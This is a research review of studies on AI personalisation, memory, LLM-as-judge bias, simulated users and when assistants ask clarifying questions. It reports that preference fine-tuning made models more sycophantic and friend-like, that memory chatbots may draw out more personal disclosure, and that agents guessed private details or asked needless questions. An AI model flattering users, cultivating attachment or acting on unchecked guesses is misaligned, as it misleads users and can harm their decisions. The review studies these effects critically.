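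People's choices were also inconsistent. Ten participants judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had originally thought one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had thought it slightly better. Random choices bring the percentages preferring each kind of answer closer together, so memory could improve or worsen answers more than the averages suggest.

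The requests were not typical either. A language model screened the pairs of answers and kept the 15 for each person that differed most because of memory. With ordinary requests, participants would presumably have rated the two answers about the same more often. The researchers also tried to leave out requests that depended on an earlier conversation, which are probably the ones where memory helps most. They told participants that the answers differed in how they used memory, which may have led some to look for personal references and judge them more harshly or kindly than usual.

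### Training on one person's ratings or everyone's

In that study, the models received personal information only through the prompt. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues also tested personalisation through training. In September 2025, 530 of the original PRISM participants returned, almost two years after they had rated answers for the dataset. Each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

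- the unmodified model, Llama 3.1 8B
- a pooled model, which was the same model after preference fine-tuning on all the PRISM ratings
- an individual model, fine-tuned on the same ratings with P-DPO, which also learns a set of vectors for each person
- a prompted model, which was the 8B or 70B version of Llama with the participant's demographic details in its prompt, either alone or with a profile written by GPT-4o

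Participants had four conversations with each model: one on any subject, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. They chose their favourite first answer, continued the conversation for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated the models. They also stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each, up to $10. The last three columns of the table compare each model with the unmodified one.

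| Model | Favourite first answer | Odds of ranking first | Rating out of 100 | Weekly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | 1.7 times | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.6 times | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.8 times | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the prompted one, but individual data added little beyond pooled data. The pooled model achieved three-quarters of the individual model's gain in ratings. The remaining difference of about 1.5 points was statistically significant, but the difference in first-place rankings was not. Kirk and colleagues estimate from the full rankings that people would rank the individual model above the pooled one 51% of the time and above the prompted one 65% of the time.

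The two-year gap may have reduced the benefit of individual data. When participants saw the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. But the individual model had learned from their ratings, which may have changed more than the descriptions as participants gained experience with language models. The share who used them daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

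As another explanation, Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled model may already personalise its answers to some extent. People who ask similar questions may want similar kinds of answer, so a model trained on everyone's ratings can learn which kinds of answer suit a request without knowing who sent it. If participants raised the same subjects as they had two years earlier, their individual vectors would have added little.

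The prompted model did surprisingly poorly, given that it had personal information the unmodified model lacked. Its shorter answers explain much of this result. Its first answers averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the unmodified model and 355 for the fine-tuned models, and the odds that participants would choose an answer rose 57% with each extra 100 characters. After the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted model's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant.

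The individual model kept a significant advantage over the unmodified one after the same adjustment. Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that individual data does more than lengthen answers. But the unmodified model had no PRISM training, so the advantage may also come from what the individual model learned from everyone else's ratings.

These results are weak evidence about how well prompting works in the best current assistants, because Kirk and colleagues used small models and did not optimise the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with stronger models, but in their experiment participants were less likely to choose the first answer from the larger 70B version than from the 8B version.

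### What people rewarded and what they found acceptable

To find out what else fine-tuning had changed, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' answers from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the other two for sycophancy, 0.46 points higher for specificity and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, which means acting more like a friend than a tool. The table compares these changes with how much participants rewarded each trait, after adjusting for length and the other traits. The last column is the product of the two figures, which roughly estimates how much each change contributed to the ratings.

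| Trait | Increase with fine-tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

The calculation assumes that the traits caused the higher ratings, which the experiment can't show. If they did, specificity contributed the most, but flattery and friendliness together contributed almost as much. This sycophancy came from training on what people rate highly. It didn't require remembering anything about the user, since the pooled model had no personal information.

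Kirk and colleagues also asked participants how useful they would find six ways of personalising an assistant, how comfortable they would be with each, and how much control each would leave them. Methods that use what people deliberately tell the system averaged 74 out of 100, and methods that infer things about them averaged 53.

| Source of information | Average acceptability |
|---|---|
| Written instructions | 76 |
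| Ratings of answers | 73 |
| Full chat history | 64 |
| Demographic details | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | 50 |
| Physical reactions, recorded by a camera | 36 |

Participants rated chat history 71 for usefulness but only 58 for control and 62 for comfort. The survey did not cover clarifying questions. Like standing instructions, these rely on what the user chooses to say, so people might find them acceptable, but they interrupt the user and standing instructions do not.

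Participants liked the idea of written instructions best, but the experiment did not test a model that simply followed the instructions they had written. The prompted model received their 2023 descriptions only through GPT-4o's profiles, and only for participants whose prompt included a profile. Its low ratings are therefore weak evidence against letting people write their own instructions.

### Human and simulated judgements

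Asking hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so many of the experiments in earlier sections used language models as judges or as simulated users. The memory study and PRISM-X both compared these models with the people they replaced.

In the memory study, the researchers tested automatic judges on the 291 pairs with a clear preference. One judge, GPT-5.2, was given the request, the memories and both answers. Another, the reward model Skywork, scored the answers with and without access to the memories.

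| Judge | Chose the answer with memory | Agreed with the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 45.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 57.9% |
| Skywork, with access to the memories | 81.1% | 52.9% |
| Skywork, without access to the memories | 19.6% | 58.8% |

These judges were hardly better than a rule of always choosing the answer without memory, which would have agreed with participants 55.0% of the time. Skywork's bias reversed when it was not given the memories, probably because an answer that mentions the user's hobbies then looks odd. GPT-5.2's confidence averaged 74 out of 100 when it was wrong and 77 when it was right. Telling it not to reward personal references for their own sake raised its agreement with participants only to about 60%.

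Researchers who relied on GPT-5.2 as the judge would therefore have concluded that memory improves answers, although participants slightly preferred the answers without it. This disagreement matters more when the judge has to decide which answer a user would like than when a benchmark checks whether an answer respects a particular preference, such as avoiding jazz.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found a similar bias. Human annotators thought personalised answers were no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases, while language models widely rated the personalised answers as better. The annotators were not the users themselves, so they could judge whether an answer suited a description of the user but not whether that user would have liked it.

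The same researchers found that invented conversations make learning about a user look easier than it is. They had a language model extract lasting facts and preferences from conversations, and annotators judged whether the evidence supported each one. Annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts and preferences from real conversations, compared with invented ones. The most common fault was generalising from too little evidence, such as concluding that someone is learning French because they once asked for a translation. The model also mistook the content of a task for information about the user. For example, it concluded from a fictional cover letter that the user had worked in marketing for five years.

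Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to flag poorly supported profile entries and sent these back for revision. In a test on 250 entries, this raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to over 90%. Better checking can keep many false entries out of a profile, but an accurate profile does not guarantee that the user will prefer the answer.

Kirk and colleagues repeated their whole experiment using GPT-4o to simulate each participant from the person's demographic details, values and description of ideal AI behaviour. The simulated users' average rankings of the four models were very close to those of the real participants, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 in two versions of the test. The simulations were much worse at predicting what each person would prefer.

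| Source of the ranking | Matched the participant's favourite model |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0% |
| Simulated user, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| Simulated user, reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% |

Simulated users could therefore help a developer reject a poor method, but they are unreliable on the main question here, whether individual data improves on pooled data. When they read the participants' conversations, they ranked the pooled model above the individual one, reversing the small difference people reported. By contrast, the original test of P-DPO, in which GPT-4o played PRISM users, made individual data look better than real people's judgements did, although that test counted ties as successes.

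The order of the models also strongly influenced simulated users. After their own conversations, they ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last model best 7.2% of the time. For real participants, the figures were 24.1% and 28.6%. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order, so this bias did not favour any one model, but it made individual judgements less informative.

The conversations also differed. Simulated users tended to discuss familiar debates, such as remote work and universal basic income, while real people also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. On scales from 1 to 10, simulated users scored 3.9 for volunteering personal information, compared with 2.5 for real people, and were more likely to repeat details from their profiles word for word. An assistant that learns from conversation would therefore have more personal information to learn from in a simulation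 than in real use.

Simulations may also miss how sycophancy builds up. When real users became more sycophantic, the model tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, which in turn encouraged the user. With simulated users, the model became less sycophantic instead.

GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that researchers have since developed better ways to simulate users. Simulation also seems to work better when users have something definite to describe, as in Dai and colleagues' shopping test.

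### Five days of relationship advice

The memory study and PRISM-X recorded what people thought of answers soon after they read them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer, in a randomised trial at Google DeepMind. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, on topics such as setting boundaries and planning a difficult conversation.

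The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The control group's chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. The survey group's chatbot had a profile that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a long questionnaire about the person's personality, values, recent life events and hobbies. The memory group's chatbot had a running summary of the person's earlier sessions. Everyone had completed the questionnaire, and nobody knew which group they were in.

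Participants noticed the personalisation. On a seven-point scale, the memory group rated their chatbot 0.80 points more personalised than the control group did, and the survey group 0.94 points more. But neither group found the chatbot significantly more useful, competent or likeable than the control group did, or felt significantly closer to it. The groups also didn't differ significantly in how much they regretted sharing information or how creepy they found the chatbot.

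Repeated use was associated with more change than personalisation was. In all three groups, people's feelings of closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points a day on a seven-point scale, or 0.6 points from the first day to the last. They also found it more useful and competent, described their conversations as deeper, and became more willing to act on its advice. Repeated use may not explain all of these changes, because every participant used a chatbot, the topic changed each day, and the analysis included only people who completed all five sessions.

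The two sources of personal information had different effects on how much people disclosed. All three groups described their conversations as about equally intimate. A language model also counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts about themselves that people mentioned. This count rose by 0.16 a day in the control group and by 0.10 a day more than that in the memory group. The survey group's count rose no faster than the control group's. Over the five days, the count averaged 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance.

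These counts were exploratory, but they suggest that a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may encourage people to say more without feeling that they have opened up more. The extra disclosures would then go into the summary for the next session, which could encourage further disclosure. Whether that is welcome depends on whether people would endorse the disclosures if they saw them listed.

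Both personalised groups were initially less willing than the control group to act on advice. After the first session, the memory group scored 0.34 points lower on a seven-point scale, and the survey group 0.39 points lower. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know about someone before the two have built a rapport.

This explanation can't account for the memory group, because its chatbot had no earlier sessions to draw on that day. But both personalised chatbots, unlike the control group's, had a long prompt telling them that very few of their responses should be generic. This instruction may have put people off even when the chatbot had nothing to personalise with, which fits the poor result for aggressive prompting in the memory study.

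The survey group's willingness to act on advice then rose 0.05 points a day faster than the control group's, which closed about half the gap by the last session. The memory group's gap did not narrow significantly. In a separate task at the end, people listed uses for a paperclip with the help of AI suggestions, half of them impossible. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. The memory group accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, though the researchers did not correct this result for multiple comparisons.

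By the end, the survey group was more comfortable than the control group with asking human experts, such as therapists, for advice, but the memory group was not. Akbulut and colleagues speculate that a chatbot working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a person, than one that draws on earlier conversations. They did not test this explanation.

### Why preference, perceived personalisation and benefit can diverge

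People often can't tell whether an answer is personalised. In PRISM-X, participants also chose which first answer felt most personalised to them. Their odds of choosing the pooled model were 1.5 times those for the unmodified model, although neither model had any information about them. The odds for the prompted model, which had such information, were only 0.8 times those for the unmodified model. In 79% of cases, participants chose their favourite answer as the most personalised, so they may have assumed that an answer they liked had been written for them.

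People may not value personalisation even when they notice it. Participants in the five-day trial recognised that the chatbot knew about them but did not find it more useful. The most noticeable uses of memory, such as mentioning someone's hobbies, may not improve the answer. Users cannot see some of the most valuable uses. For example, a user with a peanut allergy who receives a recipe without peanuts may not realise that the assistant left peanuts out, and so may rate the recipe no higher than someone without an allergy would.

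People also rate an answer before they know its consequences. Suppose someone asks for help preparing for a difficult conversation with their sister, and the assistant remembers several complaints about her. An answer that treats the complaints as fair may feel perceptive and get a high rating. If it leads the user to start the conversation with an accusation, it has made things worse, but the developer will already have received the high rating. The rewards for sycophancy in PRISM-X show how fine-tuning on these ratings could make such answers more common.

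None of the three experiments measured whether the advice worked. Akbulut and colleagues cite a separate study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that people were quick to act on a chatbot's personal advice but no better off for it.

Short comparisons can also miss benefits. Someone who uses an assistant for months may value not having to explain their job or allergies again, even if this would not make them prefer any single answer. A test that supplies the requests cannot measure the effort of writing them. A single rating may also miss drawbacks of longer use. Akbulut and colleagues describe an earlier trial that varied whether a chatbot could see past conversations. Access had no effect on how appealing people found the chatbot or on their social and emotional health, but it made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool.

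## Whether models ask well, and whether history spares questions

A clarifying question helps only if the model asks it at the right time. A model can go wrong by answering when it should have checked what the user wanted, or by asking when it could already have answered or the user has made clear that they don't want more questions. Interaction history should help models avoid unnecessary questions by letting them look up what they would otherwise have to ask.

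### Asking too little and asking too much

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured both errors in ten models, using 1,020 ambiguous requests. In one example, a user wants a plan for a three-day trip, and the model asks about the destination, dates and budget. A simulated user then replies in one of six ways. If the reply is precise (Kyoto, 12 to 14 March, about $800) or the user declines to choose ("Anything is fine"), the model should answer. If the reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong, the model should ask again.

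| Model | Answered when it should have asked | Asked after a precise reply | Asked after the user declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 63% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 51% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19% | 31% | 59% |
| o3 | 32% | 44% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 3% | 27% |
| Average of all ten | 22% | 34% | 56% |

Models that seldom answered too early often kept asking unnecessary questions. Much of the difference between models therefore seems to come from how readily they ask, rather than from skill in judging when to ask.

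Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, especially as a conversation goes on. The table doesn't support the first claim, since asking too much was the more common error. Their evidence for the second is a fall in average accuracy from 77% on the opening request to 54% on the next turn. But this fall may be due more to the scoring than to worse judgement, because the later scores look cumulative, as if a model got credit only when its earlier decision was also right. GPT-4.1 was right on 77.7% of opening requests and 72.1% of the replies. Multiplying these gives 56.0%, which is close to its reported second-turn score of 56.9%.

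The researchers also built a system that tracks which details are missing and predicts which of the six types of user it is talking to. With Llama 3.1 8B, it raised average accuracy from 71.2% to 88.4% and cut needless questions after a refusal from 56% to 18%. However, the system chose from the same six types used to write the test, and real users fit such types less neatly. The benchmark also counts any question after a precise reply as a mistake, though someone planning a trip to Kyoto might be glad to be asked where they are travelling from.

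### Finding a preference and then using it

Even a model that asks at the right time may ask about the wrong thing. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) gave simulated users up to three hidden preferences and let four small models ask up to ten questions, one per turn. After each reply the model wrote an answer, which succeeded only if it met every preference. Success depended largely on the subject. With three preferences, all the models succeeded about 90% of the time on medical care but only 20% to 50% on shopping.

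One simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about diet only in its fifth, after asking about regions of India, the dishes of one region and local festivals. Models most often made errors after finding a preference, by neglecting it later in the conversation or applying it only in part.

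In a separate test, the assistant showed a draft summary with each question, and the user could comment on the draft instead of answering. Success rose from 64–80% to 80–100%. People may find it easier to object to a draft than to answer questions about an imagined one, but this test can't show that, because the simulated users could check the draft against a written list of their preferences.

### What history can and cannot replace

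Researchers can tell whether a question was necessary only if they know what the model could have learned from the user's history. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates details the history provides from details the agent has to ask for. It tests phone-use agents, which are models that operate a phone's apps for the user, on 130 tasks. The tasks run on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and a record of 3,051 past events for one invented user. When he asks the agent to "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", it can find the restaurant in his past reservations but has to ask him for the time and the number of people.

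The researchers sorted every missing detail into one of these two kinds and checked that the history supported the details an agent was meant to infer. The table gives the share of each kind that seven agents got right. It also shows how many details the agents asked about, out of those only the user knew, and what share of their requests for information were necessary.

| Agent | Tasks fully right | Details in the history | Details only the user knew | Necessary details asked about | Requests that were necessary |
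|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 77.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 70.6% |

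The agents could operate the apps. Claude Opus 5 completed 91.6% of the required actions, but often with the wrong details. All seven agents asked too little, and up to 40% of their questions were unnecessary. They got more of the user's private details right than they asked about, so they must have guessed some correctly.

Sometimes an agent overlooked a choice. When a task left out the dates of a round trip, one agent kept the dates that the app had filled in. In other cases the agent noticed the choice, and Qwen3.8-27B often raised the possibility of asking in its written reasoning, then argued for a guess. Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the user's preferred option was unavailable, so a visible obstacle seems to prompt a question more readily than a missing detail does.

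Ning and colleagues then varied how much history the agents could see. Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 events most relevant to the task. Giving it the full record brought no further improvement. With history, a larger share of its questions were necessary, because it no longer asked for what the record contained. But history also seems to have discouraged some necessary questions, since the share of necessary details the model asked about fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with all of it.

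A separate clarification step had a different effect. Before acting, the agent had to read the task and the history, list what neither settled, and ask about it.

| | Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 with the step | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-27B with the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully right | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
| Details in the history | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Details only the user knew | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
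| Necessary details asked about | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Requests that were necessary | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Messages to the user per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

For every 100 details that only the user knew, Sonnet originally asked about 26 and made 17 needless requests. With the extra step, it asked about 85 and made 115 needless requests. Qwen went from asking about 21 details to 69, and from 9 needless requests to 44. With the step, Qwen asked about fewer of the details than Sonnet but made about half as many needless requests for each one.

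Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a question burdens the user, as in the earlier formula for a question's value. Sonnet sent 1.13 more messages per task and got 14.6 more tasks in every hundred fully right. If a failed task has zero value, the extra messages are worthwhile as long as each one bothers the user less than about 13% as much as a completed task pleases them. Some failures are worse than doing nothing, such as booking a table for the wrong evening, which strengthens the case for asking.

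The benchmark probably overstates the harm from guessing, because the researchers tried to choose private details that differed from the apps' default settings. It also has only one invented user, so it can't show how much the results depend on how regular a person's habits are.

### Whether users have to repeat how they want to be helped

Memory could also spare users from repeating how they want an assistant to work, such as whether it should check before sending a message, or whether it should ask for missing information all at once or bit by bit. *Why Bother Me Again?* tests this with four simulated users based on disguised characters from two American television comedies. Each user has 14 preferences for work and 14 for personal life. Over 99 sessions spanning four months, the users react to what the assistant does but never state their preferences directly. Five of each user's preferences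 change during that time.

The table averages the results for four models. The last two columns count a preference only if the agent chose correctly both times.

| What the agent had | Right setting | Right at work and in personal life, where they differ | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Simple retrieval | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
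| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Notes in a file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| The preference itself | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Choosing at random would have been right 45.2% of the time. With four months of memory, three of the systems did no better than that, and the fourth did about ten percentage points better. When the agents made their choices, the three retrieval systems had supplied a usable preference in 7 of 334 cases, and the notes file in 60 of 111. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the agent sent unprompted. Simple retrieval found the reminder but not the objection, although both were in its store. A complaint about the assistant's manner may not resemble the current task, so a search by similarity can miss it.

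When the agents received the correct preference in plain words, they almost always chose the right setting. This result supports using standing instructions, but the researchers gave the agents only the one preference that mattered. An instruction covering all 28 preferences would be a harder test.

Choosing the right setting also didn't guarantee the right behaviour. For example, one agent chose to hide its reasoning, as the user wanted, but then added a section with three reasons for the day it had picked. For the five hardest settings, only 60% of replies followed the preference well, compared with 95% for the others. Two of those five concern how the agent should gather missing information, and there the agents mostly asked too little and acted on assumptions.

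### When information arrives over several turns

A less obvious drawback of a clarifying question is that it spreads the request over more than one turn. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects a model's work. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents, and broke each into pieces. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. A simulated user first asks only how long it will take Jay to be ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per turn.

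Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower when the instruction was split over several turns than when it was given complete. The same pieces listed in one message gave 95.1% of the original performance, so breaking up the text was not the cause. The researchers ran each instruction ten times. The score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models could still do the tasks, but much less reliably. They tended to attempt a full answer too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on that answer even after the user had supplied the facts. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two turns were enough to cause the problem.

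The researchers also tried repeating the information, on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 93.0% | 86.8% |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| One piece per turn | 59.1% | 50.4% |
| One piece per turn, each message repeating the earlier ones | 65.3% | 61.8% |
| One piece per turn, then all of them repeated at the end | 76.6% | 66.5% |

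Repeating all the information at the end of the conversation recovered about half of the loss, while giving the same information in a new conversation recovered nearly all of it. The final message held the same facts in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have caused most of the remaining loss.

These results are a weaker argument against clarifying questions than they seem. An assistant that doesn't ask never gets the complete instruction, only the opening message, and nobody can work out from that when Jay will be ready. The simulated user also supplied new facts whether or not the model had asked for them, and the models did badly largely because they answered before they had enough information. Laban and colleagues found no drop in performance on translation tasks, where the model could handle each new sentence separately.

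Newer models still have the problem. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on these models and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, with some models losing only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same method with a scale from 0 to 1, on which GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137, Grok 4.5 lost 0.164 and the older GPT-4o lost 0.193. Grok had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest loss, so testing models only that way may not identify the best one for a long exchange.

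Retrieval doesn't remove the loss either. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), it improved answers, but every retrieval method still did worse when questions were given in pieces, partly because the fragments changed what the search found. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports a similar decline with real patients' questions, where GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 two turns later. That decline is weaker evidence than a comparison that keeps the information the same, because follow-up questions may be harder.

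### Asking correctly and answering wrongly

A model may also ask at the right moment and still get the answer wrong. Su and Healey (2026) trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on conversations about companies' financial tables in *Clarification Is Not Enough*. Before training, the models almost never asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. Afterwards they asked 68% and 71% of the time, but when they asked, their final answers were right only 28% and 18% of the time.

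Su and Healey conclude that the main difficulty is interpreting the user's reply. Their test doesn't isolate this, because it counted any clarifying question as the correct action. If the model asked about the wrong thing, the simulated user replied only that the question was irrelevant, and the model had to answer without the missing fact, so some of the failures resulted from bad questions.

Larger and newer models seem to use replies better. With the clarification step in iPrefBench, Sonnet 5 asked about 85% of the details that only the user knew and got 82% of them right. Qwen3.8-27B asked about 69% and got 65% right. However, a phone agent mostly has to copy a time or a number into a form, while answering a question about a company's accounts may also require a calculation.

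### Removing the model's earlier answers

If a model's own premature answers mislead it, removing them should help. Li and colleagues tested this by replaying finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged and every earlier reply from the model replaced by the word "Acknowledged". The model then wrote its final answer again. The average score over 2,973 conversations rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required commands for other software. They fell by 0.133 on programming, presumably because the model had lost code it needed.

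Among conversations whose result was either right or wrong, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these results would have changed anyway, since a model may answer differently when it tries again. But in 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, the edit raised scores by 0.36 more than trying again with the history intact.

The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. About 32% of the replacements helped, 11% did harm and the rest made no difference. A reply's recency barely predicted whether replacing it would help, so a rule that drops the oldest turns would not single out the harmful ones.

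Models may need less of a conversation's history than they normally receive. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in real conversations, models often did about as well with a reduced history as with the full one, partly because many follow-up messages contained enough instruction on their own.

Another remedy is to rewrite the user's input. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop in performance to models misreading what users mean, and reports that having a second model restate the input before the first acts on it recovers much of it. But in APeB, using users' histories to rewrite vague shopping queries gained less than two points. Rewriting may have helped more in the multi-turn conversations because the user had already supplied everything the model needed, though in pieces, and the rewrite only had to combine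 them.

### When to ask, when to restate and what to store

To decide whether to ask, an assistant should list the choices a task requires and check what information it has for each. For the restaurant booking, the user's history supplies the restaurant but nothing supplies the time or party size, so the assistant should ask for both in one message before it opens the app. The check has to include the history, because an assistant told only to ask more would ask needless questions. If the user says anything is fine, the assistant should choose, say what it has assumed, and not ask again.

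For a piece of writing, a short draft may reveal more about what the user wants than a question would. But the draft stays in the conversation, and the model may keep building on it. Once the user has corrected it, the assistant should restate the completed request in one message and work from that, as in "Book Harborline Seafood tomorrow at 7:30 pm for four people". If the assistant shows the restatement to the user, they can catch mistakes, which is most useful before the assistant spends money or sends something. Assistants don't reliably restate requests this way, so Laban and colleagues suggest that users ask for a summary of everything they have said so far and paste it into a new conversation. For programming, the new conversation should include the current code but not the abandoned attempts.

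Most replies to clarifying questions are not worth storing as preferences. A user who wants a table for four tomorrow may not want one next month, and an assistant that remembers the request as a habit may book for four without asking. A complaint about how the assistant works, such as "At work, don't send reminders unless I ask", is worth keeping, along with its date and the context it applies to. It should go in a standing instruction or a short file of notes that the model sees every time, because a search based on the next task will probably miss it.
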